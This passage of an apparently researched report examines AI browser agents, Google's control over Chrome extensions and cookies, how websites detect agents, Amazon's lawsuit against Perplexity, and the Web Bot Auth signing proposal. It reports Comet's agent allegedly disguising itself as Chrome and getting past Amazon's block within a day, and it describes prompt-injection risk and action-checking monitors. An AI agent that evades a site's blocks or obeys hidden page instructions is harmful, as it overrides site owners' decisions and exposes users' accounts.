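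MarketBeat put Opera's annualised revenue at $2.43 per user in early 2026. One person on Dia's cheaper paid plan brings in $240 a year, as much as about a hundred average Opera users. Much of that money may go on running the models, but this revenue per user explains how a company can sustain an AI browser with far too few users to threaten Google.

### What the user figures measure

Public figures for AI browsers are scarce, and most of them count something broader than the browser:

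| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Well into the double-digit millions" of monthly users in early 2026 | Airefs, with no exact number | Comet |
| About 100 million monthly users in February 2026 | Sacra | All of Perplexity's products |
| 4.31% of the visits that AI chatbots sent to other websites in August 2026 | Traffic share reported by Airefs | All of Perplexity's products |
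| 288 million monthly users in early 2026 | Opera's results, reported by MarketBeat | All of Opera's browsers |

The Comet figure would put the browser at the lower end of Srinivas's goal for 2026. But the figure is vague, it dates from before Perplexity began charging credits for browser control, and Airefs found no newer one. The monthly count may also include people who tried Comet once and went back to Chrome.

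The only figure based on traffic, however, shows Perplexity's share of visits from chatbots falling from 7.73 percent in April to 4.31 percent in August, as Google's Gemini pulled further ahead. Perplexity could have lost share without losing users, because the total was changing too. The figure also doesn't isolate Comet. Browser statistics may not help much either, because a browser built on Chromium can identify itself to websites as Chrome, and a traffic counter that relies on this label will count its visits as Chrome's.

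### What a whole browser costs its maker

A company that builds on Chromium doesn't have to write a browser from scratch, but it has to keep up with Google's changes and deliver them to its own users. Security fixes are the most urgent, because once Google publishes one, an attacker can compare the new code with the old, find the flaw and use it against browsers that haven't been updated.

Dia's records give an idea of the work involved. Dia (2026) lists thirteen numbered Mac versions from August to October, and the browser moved to two new versions of Chromium in October. In June, Dia issued an update with important security fixes. Details of the update appeared on Reddit before they appeared on Dia's own site, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

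A built-in browser doesn't avoid this cost, because an agent that visits unfamiliar websites all day needs the fixes at least as much as a person does.

Another problem is how much people keep in their old browser. A bookkeeper who moves from Chrome to Comet has to bring bookmarks, saved passwords and perhaps an accounting extension, and change years of habits. Switching is difficult even when the same company makes both browsers. In October The Browser Company was emailing Arc users to say that Dia had everything they loved (Sudhanshu K, 2026, *Arc might soon be abandoned as Atlassian pushes users towards Dia*). To make this true, its developers spent that month copying Arc's pinned tabs, the order in which its new tabs open and its folders for tracking programmers' work into Dia.

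Claude's built-in browser avoids nearly all of this, because the bookkeeper signs in to the supplier's portal there and leaves everything else in Chrome. It also matters little to users if new tabs open in an unfamiliar place when the agent is using the browser.

A company that builds a whole browser also has to repeat much of the work for each operating system. Dia came out on Windows in October 2026, a year after Atlassian bought it, and four more Windows versions followed that month. These updates added features that Mac users already had, along with syncing between the two systems. One fixed keyboard shortcuts that interfered with typing on international keyboards. Dia's developers also had to repair the animation for dragging a tab into its own window, which Apple's new version of macOS had broken.

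Anthropic avoids only part of this work. It already has a desktop app for each operating system, and it doesn't need to perfect the details that people notice in a browser they use all day. But differences between systems still cause problems, such as the limits on importing logins on Windows. Anthropic has also skipped a phone version, which a company trying to replace Chrome could hardly do.

The cost of becoming the default browser, the one that opens when someone clicks a link in an email, is the hardest to estimate. Microsoft gets a head start by shipping Edge with Windows. Smaller companies need a deal, a lot of persuasion or help from regulators. Opera (2026), for example, links its growth on phones in Europe to an EU-required screen where iPhone users choose a browser.

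Perplexity's experience in India shows that a deal can attract users but may not keep them. In July 2025, it partnered with Airtel, a phone company, to offer 360 million customers a free year of its Pro plan. People downloaded Perplexity's app 56 million times during the seven months of the offer, according to Airefs. Monthly users peaked at 22 million in October 2025 and had fallen to nearly 14 million by July 2026. These figures are for Perplexity's search app, not its browser, Comet, but a browser depends even more on habit because people have to make it their default or choose it every time they go online.

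Anthropic doesn't need anyone to make Claude's browser the default, because the app opens it when a task requires a website. Anthropic still has to persuade people to install the app, however, and the built-in browser is used only for tasks that people think to give Claude, while a default browser can offer its AI on every page a person visits.

Perplexity can now reach people who never install Comet, because Chrome has a Perplexity search integration. Perplexity gained this place in Chrome, on Google's terms, a year after failing to buy the browser. Dia adopted what its release notes call "Chrome's Perplexity search integration" when it moved to a new version of Chromium in October.

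## What power does Google have over agents that use Chrome?

Google decides whether an AI company's extension can stay in the Chrome Web Store, what the extension can do inside Chrome, and how easily another program can copy a user's logins from Chrome. An AI company with its own browser avoids most of this control, but Chrome's cookie protection still affects it, and its browser may still depend on Chromium. There is no clear public evidence that Google has used these powers against a rival's agent, but it has a motive to do so because it now sells its own agent in Chrome.

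### How much of the web goes through Chrome

Chrome accounted for 68.8 percent of the world's web traffic in October 2026, close to the July figure that Gizmodo cited. Both numbers come from Statcounter, whose tracking code runs on more than a million websites. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Statcounter counts page views, not people, so someone who loads one page in Safari and 500 in Chrome adds almost nothing to Safari's share.

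Statcounter doesn't adjust for the size of each country's online population either. In the sample it describes, from July 2022, Turkey supplied 432 million page views and China only 213 million. Other counts use different websites and get different results. On Wikipedia and its sister sites, Chrome had 53.9 percent of the traffic in July 2026, while the internet company Cloudflare put Chrome's share at 68 percent. Statcounter's figure for September was 65.6 percent, about three points below October's, and the company can revise its numbers for 45 days. These figures probably don't support an estimate more precise than "about two-thirds".

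Statcounter found that Comet, Dia and Atlas all identified themselves to websites as Chrome, so it counts their traffic in Chrome's market share. If Claude's built-in browser does the same, a user could move hours of work out of Chrome every week without changing Chrome's measured share. Statcounter also removes bot traffic, which may exclude some agents' visits. Chrome's market share is therefore a poor measure of whether AI companies are taking work away from Chrome.

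Chrome's market share gives an idea of how many people could use an extension without changing browsers. Anthropic's extension, Claude in Chrome, works on desktop and laptop computers, where Chrome's share was 67 percent in October. It doesn't run on smartphones, where Chrome's share was 70 percent.

### Google's own agent

Google launched auto browse in late January 2026 for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States, at first only on computers. On 18 August, Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported that Gemini in Chrome was reaching Android phones across the country. Anyone could use it to summarise a page or ask questions about it, but auto browse still required one of the two more expensive plans. (Another report dates the Android version to May, which is probably when Google announced it.)

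Google then launched Gemini in Chrome for all Android users in India, as Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic AI machine* (2026) reported on 7 October. Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* reports that AI Pro and Ultra subscribers there also got auto browse on both computers and phones. Its examples of what auto browse can do are filling in forms and putting together a grocery order.

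In early December Google extended Chrome's auto browse feature to subscribers of AI Plus, its cheaper plan, in the United States and India. Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, announced this on 3 December and said he had used auto browse to complete a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, pointed out that Google sells AI Plus in more than 160 countries and territories, so subscribers in most of them still don't have the feature.

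Auto browse and Claude in Chrome do much the same things on a page. The differences come from where Google can put its agent and what it can connect the agent to.

The phone is the most important of these places. Google allows extensions in Chrome on computers but has never allowed them on ordinary phones. A Gemini user can tap an icon in Chrome's top bar and ask for a restaurant booking, while a Claude user can send a task from the phone to a browser on a computer but can't have Claude work in the phone's Chrome tab.

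Google can also connect Gemini to parts of Chrome that it doesn't open to other companies' agents. Auto browse can sign in through Google Password Manager with the user's permission. *Google Chrome rolling out ‘Suggested by Gemini’ autofill* (Li, 2026) reports that in October Google began letting Chrome fill in forms with details that Gemini finds in the user's Gmail. Claude can read Gmail too, through a connector or an open tab, but Anthropic can't add Claude's suggestions to Chrome's autofill menu.

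Google can also build security limits for agents into Chrome itself, underneath every page and extension. In December 2025, its Chrome security team described a system that limits which websites Google's agent can read from and which it can act on during a task. A separate model also checks each proposed action without seeing the web page, so hidden text on the page can't influence that model directly. Anthropic can write similar checks into its extension, and its classifier does a related job.

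Google's auto browse has daily limits and works only with Google's own models, so it is not necessarily the better agent. Anthropic promotes its extension partly for the work Claude can do after browsing, such as turning competitors' prices into a slide deck. Customers who prefer Claude for that work have a good reason to install the extension.

### The store's review and its data rules

Google reviews every extension and every new version before it appears in the Chrome Web Store. Review can take longer for extensions that ask for access to all websites, because a malicious one could do more damage. An agent meant to work on any website more or less has to ask for that access. If Google finds a violation, it can refuse an update or remove the extension, and in serious cases disable it in browsers that already have it.

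Google has good security reasons for this. The store had about 138,000 extensions in 2024, and some developers have sold popular, harmless ones to buyers who then used automatic updates to fill them with advertising. An agent's extension would be especially attractive to such buyers because it can already read and click on everything.

Google's review process gives it limited control over when Anthropic can release changes. Anthropic needs approval to change its code that runs inside Chrome, for instance to fix a fault or add a button. But Claude itself runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company can switch to a new model without sending anything to Google.

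Google also restricts what developers do with the data they collect. On its page about the extension, Anthropic promises to follow the store's User Data Policy, including its "Limited Use requirements". These requirements allow a developer to use browsing data to provide or improve the extension's stated purpose. They forbid selling the data to data brokers or using it for personalised advertising, and they let employees read it only in a few situations, such as when the user consents or during a security investigation.

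Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and model use, so the advertising ban probably costs it little. The ban would burden an AI company more if it wanted to sell advertisements based on what people read. Google sells such advertisements, but Gemini in Chrome is built into the browser and didn't come through the store, so Google's other privacy policies apply to it instead.

The store's rules don't cover Claude's built-in browser either. This gives Anthropic more freedom, but it also leaves users with one fewer outside company that can punish Anthropic for misusing their data. They have to rely on Anthropic's own terms and on privacy law.

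### What Chrome lets an extension do

Even an approved extension can use only the functions that Google offers. Browser agents often use Chrome's debugger function, which Google made for building and testing websites, to click, type and take screenshots reliably. While an extension is using it, Chrome normally shows a bar warning that the extension has started debugging the browser, with a button to stop it. Chrome also blocks extensions from accessing its settings pages and the Web Store, because a hijacked extension could otherwise turn off the browser's protections or install another malicious extension.

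Google's current rules for extensions, called Manifest V3, require developers to include all the code an extension runs in the package that Google reviews. Without that rule, a developer could submit a harmless extension and have it download harmful code later.

This creates an odd situation for an AI agent because nobody can review in advance what a model will decide to do, but it usually causes no problem. If Claude replies that the extension should click at a certain point on the screen, the reply is only data, and the code that performs the click is already in the package. But if a supplier's portal lists 400 invoices in a table, the quickest method may be for the model to write a short script that copies the whole table, and that script is new code. Google has allowed exceptions for code that runs through the debugger and through a function for users' own scripts. If Google narrowed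 those exceptions, an agent that used them would have to go through the table more slowly, using screenshots and clicks.

Google has already changed Chrome's extension rules in a way that damaged popular extensions. Previously, an ad blocker could inspect each request a page made and use its own code to decide whether to block it. The new rules, called Manifest V3, took this ability away from most extensions, which now give Chrome a list of what to block and leave the blocking to Chrome. Google argued that this was faster and more private, because an extension no longer had to see all of a user's traffic. Critics replied that the change weakened ad blockers and that Google makes much of its money from advertisements. Google phased out the old extensions in 2024 and 2025, and uBlock Origin, one of the best-known ad blockers, stopped working in Chrome. Its developer offers a lighter version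 that complies with the new rules.

Both sides had a point, since an extension that can read all traffic is a real danger and weaker ad blockers benefit Google. Google could one day make a similar change to Chrome that affects agents, with a sensible security reason but also a benefit to Gemini. An agent company would have little choice but to adapt or leave Chrome, and users couldn't easily tell whether security or the benefit to Gemini had mattered more to Google.

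### Controlling Chrome from outside

An AI company can also try to operate Chrome from its own desktop app, without an extension. Chrome's remote debugging connection lets another program open pages, click on them and read the cookies. Software testers have used it for years, and many early browser agents relied on it.

In March 2025, Google announced that Chrome would restrict remote debugging connections from version 136. A program can no longer use the usual startup command to connect to the user's normal Chrome profile. It has to start Chrome with a separate data folder, which doesn't contain the user's logins. Google said it made the change because thieves had turned to remote debugging to steal cookies after Google made the cookie files harder to read.

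An agent that starts Chrome this way gets a browser similar to Claude's built-in one. It is a clean browser on the user's computer, and the user has to sign in to any site the agent needs. The difference is that Chrome must be installed and Google controls it.

In December 2025, Google announced a feature that lets programmers' AI agents connect to a Chrome window that is already open, which gives them access to the user's normal profile again. The user must enable the feature in Chrome and approve the agent's request to connect, and Chrome shows a banner while the agent is in control. These steps make it hard for a thief's program to connect in secret but still let an agent connect with the user's help. The feature is some evidence against the idea that Google wanted to keep agents out, since it could have left the normal profile closed to them.

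Claude's last resort, controlling the whole screen, doesn't use this connection, so Chrome's debugging rules don't affect it.

### Why Claude can't copy Chrome's logins on Windows

The clearest example of a Google security measure that seems to have limited an Anthropic product involves cookie import. The explanation depends on where each browser keeps the encryption key for its cookies.

Chrome stores cookies in an encrypted file. Until 2024, the Windows version relied on a Windows service that protects a user's data from other people with accounts on the same computer, but not from other programs the user is running. If a bookkeeper opened an infected attachment, the malware could use this service to decrypt the Chrome cookies.

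In July 2024, with Chrome 127, Google's security team introduced App-Bound Encryption on Windows. It works roughly like this:

1. Chrome asks a separate service, which has higher privileges than ordinary programs, to encrypt the key to the cookies.
2. The service includes Chrome's identity in the encrypted data.
3. When a program later asks for the key, the service checks whether the program is Chrome.
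4. If it isn't, the service refuses.

A thief now has to gain system-level privileges or insert code into Chrome. Both are harder, and antivirus software is more likely to notice them. But the service presumably also refuses Claude's desktop app, because it isn't Chrome, even if the user wants Claude to have the cookies.

On a Mac, Chrome keeps the key in Apple's Keychain, which can ask the user whether another app may have it. On Linux, Chrome usually keeps it in the desktop's password store, which generally restricts programs run by the same user much less. Firefox doesn't encrypt its cookie file on any of the three systems, so another program that can open the user's files can read it.

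The import options have followed this pattern closely since the autumn:

| | Mac | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Chrome's cookie key is | Apple's Keychain | Behind a service that checks for Chrome | The desktop's password store |
| Import from Chrome in August 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Import from Chrome in late November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Import from Firefox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

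Anthropic lists these options on its help page without giving a reason, so the link to Chrome's encryption is an inference. The inference is strong for Windows, where Anthropic can evidently build cookie import because it works with Firefox. Import from Chrome and related browsers is missing on Windows, and Edge and Brave use the same kind of protection as Chrome.

The encryption doesn't explain why Linux users couldn't import from Chrome in August. Claude's Linux app was in beta, and Anthropic may not have finished that feature. Anthropic later added Chrome import on Linux, which left Windows as the only system without it. Windows is also the only system where Google checks which program is asking for the data, which makes the encryption a more convincing explanation there.

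Anthropic could probably find a way around the check, since security researchers have published several. But its app would then be using the same techniques as malware. Antivirus programs might block it, and Google could fix the weakness in its next update. A more legitimate method would be for the Claude in Chrome extension to read the cookies, with the user's permission, and pass them to the desktop app. But this would require the extension, which the built-in browser was supposed to make unnecessary, and the import would again be subject to the Chrome Web Store's rules.

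Apple also protects logins like this. No one can import them from Safari, probably because Apple keeps Safari's cookies in a folder that other apps can open only if the user gives them access to the whole disk.

Signing in to one supplier's portal by hand is a small nuisance for the bookkeeper with Chrome on Windows. Someone who uses thirty websites for work will find signing in by hand more of a nuisance, and may decide the extension is less trouble.

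### Logins that work on only one device

Another Google protection could eventually make cookie import less useful on every system. Device Bound Session Credentials, which Google announced in April 2024, tie a login to the computer where the user signed in. Chrome on Windows was the first browser to get them.

When a user signs in to a website that supports the system, the browser creates a pair of matching digital keys. It sends the public key to the website and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip or similar protected storage, where malware can't copy it. The website then issues a short-lived cookie, which the browser can renew only by proving that it still has the private key.

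A thief who copies the cookie can use it for a few minutes before the website rejects it. The same would happen to a cookie that a user imported into Claude's browser, because the browser could not renew it.

The system affects only websites that adopt it, and many probably won't. Google has been introducing it for its own accounts, so imported Google logins may be among the first to stop working. Users can still sign in by hand, which would give Claude's browser its own login. That login would use its own key if Anthropic supports the feature, or an ordinary cookie if the website still accepts those. An extension doesn't have this problem because it works inside the browser where the user signed in.

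### Standards for websites that agents can use

Google can also influence how websites deal with agents. An agent currently has to work out what each button on a website does. WebMCP, a proposed standard from engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let websites provide this information directly. Google made an early version available to developers in Chrome in February 2026.

With WebMCP, the supplier's portal could offer a function such as "find invoices", with a description and a field for the month. The agent would call the function with "November" and receive a list, instead of having to find the billing page, open a calendar and click a square 24 pixels wide. Google argues that this is faster and more reliable than having an agent guess how to use a page made for people.

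If the standard succeeds, rival agents could benefit as much as Gemini. Its name and basic idea come from the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI models to outside tools. But Google has two advantages in deciding the details. Website owners usually want their pages to work in Chrome before any other browser, and Google's engineers write most of Chromium. If Chrome supports one version of a feature and a rival prefers another, most website owners will probably use the version that works in Chrome.

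Google is doing something similar for shopping. In January 2026, it introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol with Shopify and several large retailers. The protocol gives agents a shared way to find and buy products, and Google said that Chrome's agent would support it. Other companies can adopt the protocol, but Google has a head start because it helped write it.

### What a company escapes with its own browser

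The table shows how each of these controls affects the five arrangements described at the beginning. It assumes that the AI companies' own browsers use Chromium, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed for Claude's.

| Google's control | Extension in Chrome | Built-in browser | Cloud browser | Standalone AI browser | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store review and data rules | Apply | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes, except for extensions that users add from Google's store | Google sets its own rules |
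| Limits on extension functions | Apply | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes for its own agent | Don't apply |
| Limits on outside programs | Mostly avoids them by working inside Chrome | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Don't apply |
| Encryption of Chrome's cookies | No effect | Probably prevents import on Windows | No effect if the user signs in there | Makes import harder on Windows | No effect |
| Logins tied to a device | No effect | Copied logins can stop working | No effect if the user signs in there | Copied logins can stop working | No effect |
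| Chromium code and web standards | Remain | Remain | Remain | Remain | Google leads both |

With a built-in browser, Anthropic avoids the rules that Google can apply to it alone. Google can refuse one company's extension, but it can't easily design cookie encryption that blocks Claude and no other program. The remaining cookie controls also matter less over time, because a user who has signed in by hand in the built-in browser no longer needs anything from Chrome.

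Claude's built-in browser still depends on Chromium. If Google removed a feature that the browser needed, Anthropic could keep the old code in its own copy, but it would have to make that code work with each new version of Chromium. This takes more work as the two versions diverge. Microsoft can afford to do much of that work. A company whose browser is one panel in a desktop app would usually find it easier to accept Google's change.

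Google can disrupt the extension, by contrast, through the Chrome Web Store or by changing Chrome's functions, but the extension can use the user's logins without copying anything. Anthropic therefore has a practical reason to keep both products. Customers could move to the built-in browser if Google restricted the extension, or return to Chrome if websites stopped accepting imported logins.

### Has Google used its power against rivals?

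Most public evidence suggests that Google hasn't used its control of Chrome to block competitors' agents. Google let Anthropic expand its extension from 1,000 testers to every paying subscriber within four months. It accepted OpenAI's Codex extension in May 2026, when OpenAI was still offering Atlas as a replacement for Chrome. Chrome also has a search integration for Perplexity. In its launch post for the built-in browser, Anthropic doesn't complain about Google's rules or give them as a reason for the change.

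The dates also make it unlikely that Google designed its security measures to stop these products. It introduced App-Bound Encryption 13 months before the first pilot of Claude in Chrome and announced the limits on remote debugging five months before it. Thieves were already using the methods that both measures restrict, so Google would have had reason to introduce them even if Claude had never used a browser. The measures do hinder some agents.

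Still, the record can't settle the question, because a slow review or a rejected update would normally stay between Google and the developer, and an AI company that depends on the store may not want to complain in public. Google's reasons for restraint could also change. It owns nearly 14 percent of Anthropic, regulators are watching how it treats competitors, and until this year it had no agent of its own in Chrome to protect.

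Google can also benefit from owning the browser without blocking anyone. Even if Claude in Chrome passed every review on the day Anthropic submitted it, most Chrome users might never think to install it.

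## Can websites shut an AI agent out?

A website can block an AI agent it detects, whoever owns the browser. Amazon wants to keep Perplexity's and Google's agents off its shopping site, even though Perplexity has its own browser and Google has Chrome. In August 2026 a US appeals court made it harder to enforce such a ban through anti-hacking law, at least when the agent works on the user's own computer. But the court left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service.

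### How a website recognises an agent

With each request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that normally gives its name and version. A site can easily check this line, but any program can send any text in it. Comet, Dia and Atlas all used Chrome's name, though not necessarily as a disguise. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent running on Chromium may identify itself as Chromium simply so that pages display properly.

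The site also sees the request's network address, which often shows whether the visitor is on a home connection or in a data centre. Some AI companies publish their agents' addresses so that sites can recognise them. But many agents run on rented servers, and Meunier and Major warn that a rented address reveals little about which company is using it.

Agents also type, scroll and move the mouse differently from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven browser agents and a group of people booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Technical details of the browser were of limited use when several agents shared them, but behaviour distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. The researchers' detector caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. Detection would be harder for a real shop, because some customers use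 password managers that fill in forms instantly, and the shop loses a sale whenever it mistakes such a customer for a bot.

Some agents leave traces in the page. According to *A Whole New World* (2025), a site can look for an extension's ID or files the extension loads, and some automation software sets a flag that any page can read. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines behaviour in the browser with the timing of traffic and details of the connection.

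No published test seems to compare extensions, built-in browsers and cloud browsers directly, but the way each works suggests what a site would see:

| Clue | Extension in the user's Chrome | Built-in browser | Cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Chrome's | The AI company's choice | The AI company's choice |
| Network address | The user's | The user's | Usually a data centre's |
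| Behaviour | The agent's, mixed with the user's | Mostly the agent's | Almost entirely the agent's |
| Traces in the page | Possibly the extension's ID or files | Possibly an automation flag | Possibly an automation flag |

A cloud browser is probably the easiest to spot, because it connects from a data centre and few human shoppers do. That fits OpenAI's warning that some sites block its cloud browser. An extension is probably the hardest, because a bookkeeper and Claude may take turns using a supplier's portal from the same browser with the same login. Claude's built-in browser is somewhere in between. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how that browser identifies itself to websites.

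### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity were already in dispute before Comet existed. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing orders for customers through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had agreed on terms.

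Comet came out the following July. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store by early August and asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly, but Perplexity refused. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* dates Amazon's technical barrier against Comet to 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got past the barrier. Amazon says the update was meant to do this, while Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string to avoid the block.

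On 31 October Amazon gave Perplexity until the afternoon of 3 November to comply, and on 4 November it sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco. It accused Perplexity of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Amazon's complaint said Perplexity falsely presented its agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome, so that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer", as quoted by Educated Guesswork. Amazon also objected to the agent entering customers' password-protected accounts, which contain their orders, addresses and payment details. It argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, and that Amazon had expressly refused. It compared Perplexity to an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for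 alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025).

Perplexity had already accused Amazon of "bullying" over its legal threat (Insurance Journal, 2025). It argues that an agent has the same permissions as the user it works for, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. By that argument, a customer who is allowed to buy batteries on Amazon is also allowed to have Comet buy them.

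Perplexity also argued in court that Comet runs on the customer's computer and that only the browser there exchanges data with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots from that computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address and card number at checkout.

### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which an appeals court held a company liable after it kept sending messages through Facebook, with users' consent, when Facebook had told it to stop. Chesney likewise found "strong evidence" that Perplexity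 was entering accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's.

The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put the order on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

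Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reported that one of the three appeal judges worried at the 11 June hearing about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban. The court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law because it probably couldn't show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

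The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The court treated Comet's agent as a tool and decided that the customer was using it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges held that this alone didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter, because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly discussed whether it was allowed to.

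Smith also urged caution because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in it against liability. If Perplexity was violating the Act, customers who used Comet on Amazon might also be committing a crime by helping it. The court doubted that Congress had intended this.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon's claim that Comet might choose a worse price or delivery method was too abstract to justify an emergency ban.

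It is still debatable whether the customer is the one acting. A customer may ask only for batteries, and the model on Perplexity's servers then selects the pages to open and the product. Amazon argued that Perplexity should be responsible for those choices. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, which left this argument open. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law, or if the company controlled the agent more closely.

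Later in August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left it in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Amazon then returned to the lower court and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it may reopen the question of access, because the August ruling depends on how Comet works. The court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026, and no injunction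 keeps Comet off Amazon in the meantime.

### Muse and the argument over permission

The evening before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI agent from Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions of use. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Meta declined, although the two companies are business partners.

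Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them but can't see them. Both statements could be true, since Meta can store a password without showing it to the model.

Amazon argues that businesses should be able to decide whether to work with an intermediary, as restaurants do with delivery apps. An agent that identifies itself is easier to monitor and to stop if it misbehaves. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon cited reports that criminals could use Comet to steal data, a risk that is hard to dismiss given prompt injection. Amazon also said Comet didn't offer customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

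Amazon has a financial motive as well. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Sponsored products are worth less if an AI model browses in the shopper's place. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with advertisements. Amazon has an experimental shopping agent, "Buy for Me", that can buy from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*.

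Security is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, but Amazon also wants the right to refuse agents that do. That would let it block even a perfectly secure agent to protect its advertising. Perplexity's argument has a weakness too. Customers don't need Amazon's permission to have a friend shop for them, but unlike a friend, Perplexity's agent sends pictures of the account to a company's servers, and one hidden instruction could mislead many customers' agents at once.

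Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot. In November 2025, Amazon added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live web pages for ChatGPT, to robots.txt, its list of bots told to stay away, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that bots can ignore the file because it isn't legally binding.

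Other retailers, including those that launched the Universal Commerce Protocol with Google, allow agents on agreed terms. Even Amazon has signalled that it may work with outside agents later, according to PYMNTS.

### A signature for agents

The leading proposal for honest identification is Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, adopted as a draft. Its authors, Meunier and Major, work for Cloudflare and Google. In the version of September 2026, it works like this:

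1. The agent's developer creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs its request to a website with the private key and includes the web address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website applies its own policy, which may be to allow the agent, limit it or block it.

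A program can copy Chrome's user-agent string in seconds, but it can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse its signature on the same site until it expires, so the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The agent can also make the signature valid for only one page.

A signature doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that a particular customer sent it, and the scheme is voluntary. It would therefore solve only part of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. If Comet's agent signed, Amazon could identify it with certainty and block it, so Perplexity has little reason to sign. Identification can also help criminals, because a malicious site that recognises an agent can show it instructions that human visitors, including security researchers, never see.

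Signing is probably easier for a cloud browser, because the private key can stay on the AI company's servers. If Anthropic put one shared key in every copy of its desktop app, somebody would eventually extract it, so Anthropic would have to give each copy its own key or sign requests on its servers. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI already signs requests from Operator, an earlier agent, and Amazon's cloud business offers customers a way to check such signatures.

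### The consequences for Claude and ChatGPT

No court has ruled on Anthropic's or OpenAI's browsers, so their legal position can only be inferred. The law firm Cooley concludes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the August decision may give AI developers some protection. Claude in Chrome, Claude's built-in browser, and OpenAI's extension and built-in browser should benefit most because they work like Comet, with a browser on the user's computer contacting the website while a model running elsewhere chooses the clicks.

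Cowork's scheduled tasks are a slightly harder case. If a bookkeeper schedules Claude to open a supplier's portal every Monday at seven, the bookkeeper may still be asleep when the task runs. But a court could still decide that the bookkeeper is the one using the portal, because the bookkeeper asked for the task.

OpenAI's cloud browser and Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud, are more legally exposed because the AI company's own computers connect to the website. Perplexity argued that its machines never contacted Amazon's, but OpenAI and Meta can't make that argument here. A court might still attribute the visit to the user who requested it, but the August ruling doesn't establish that.

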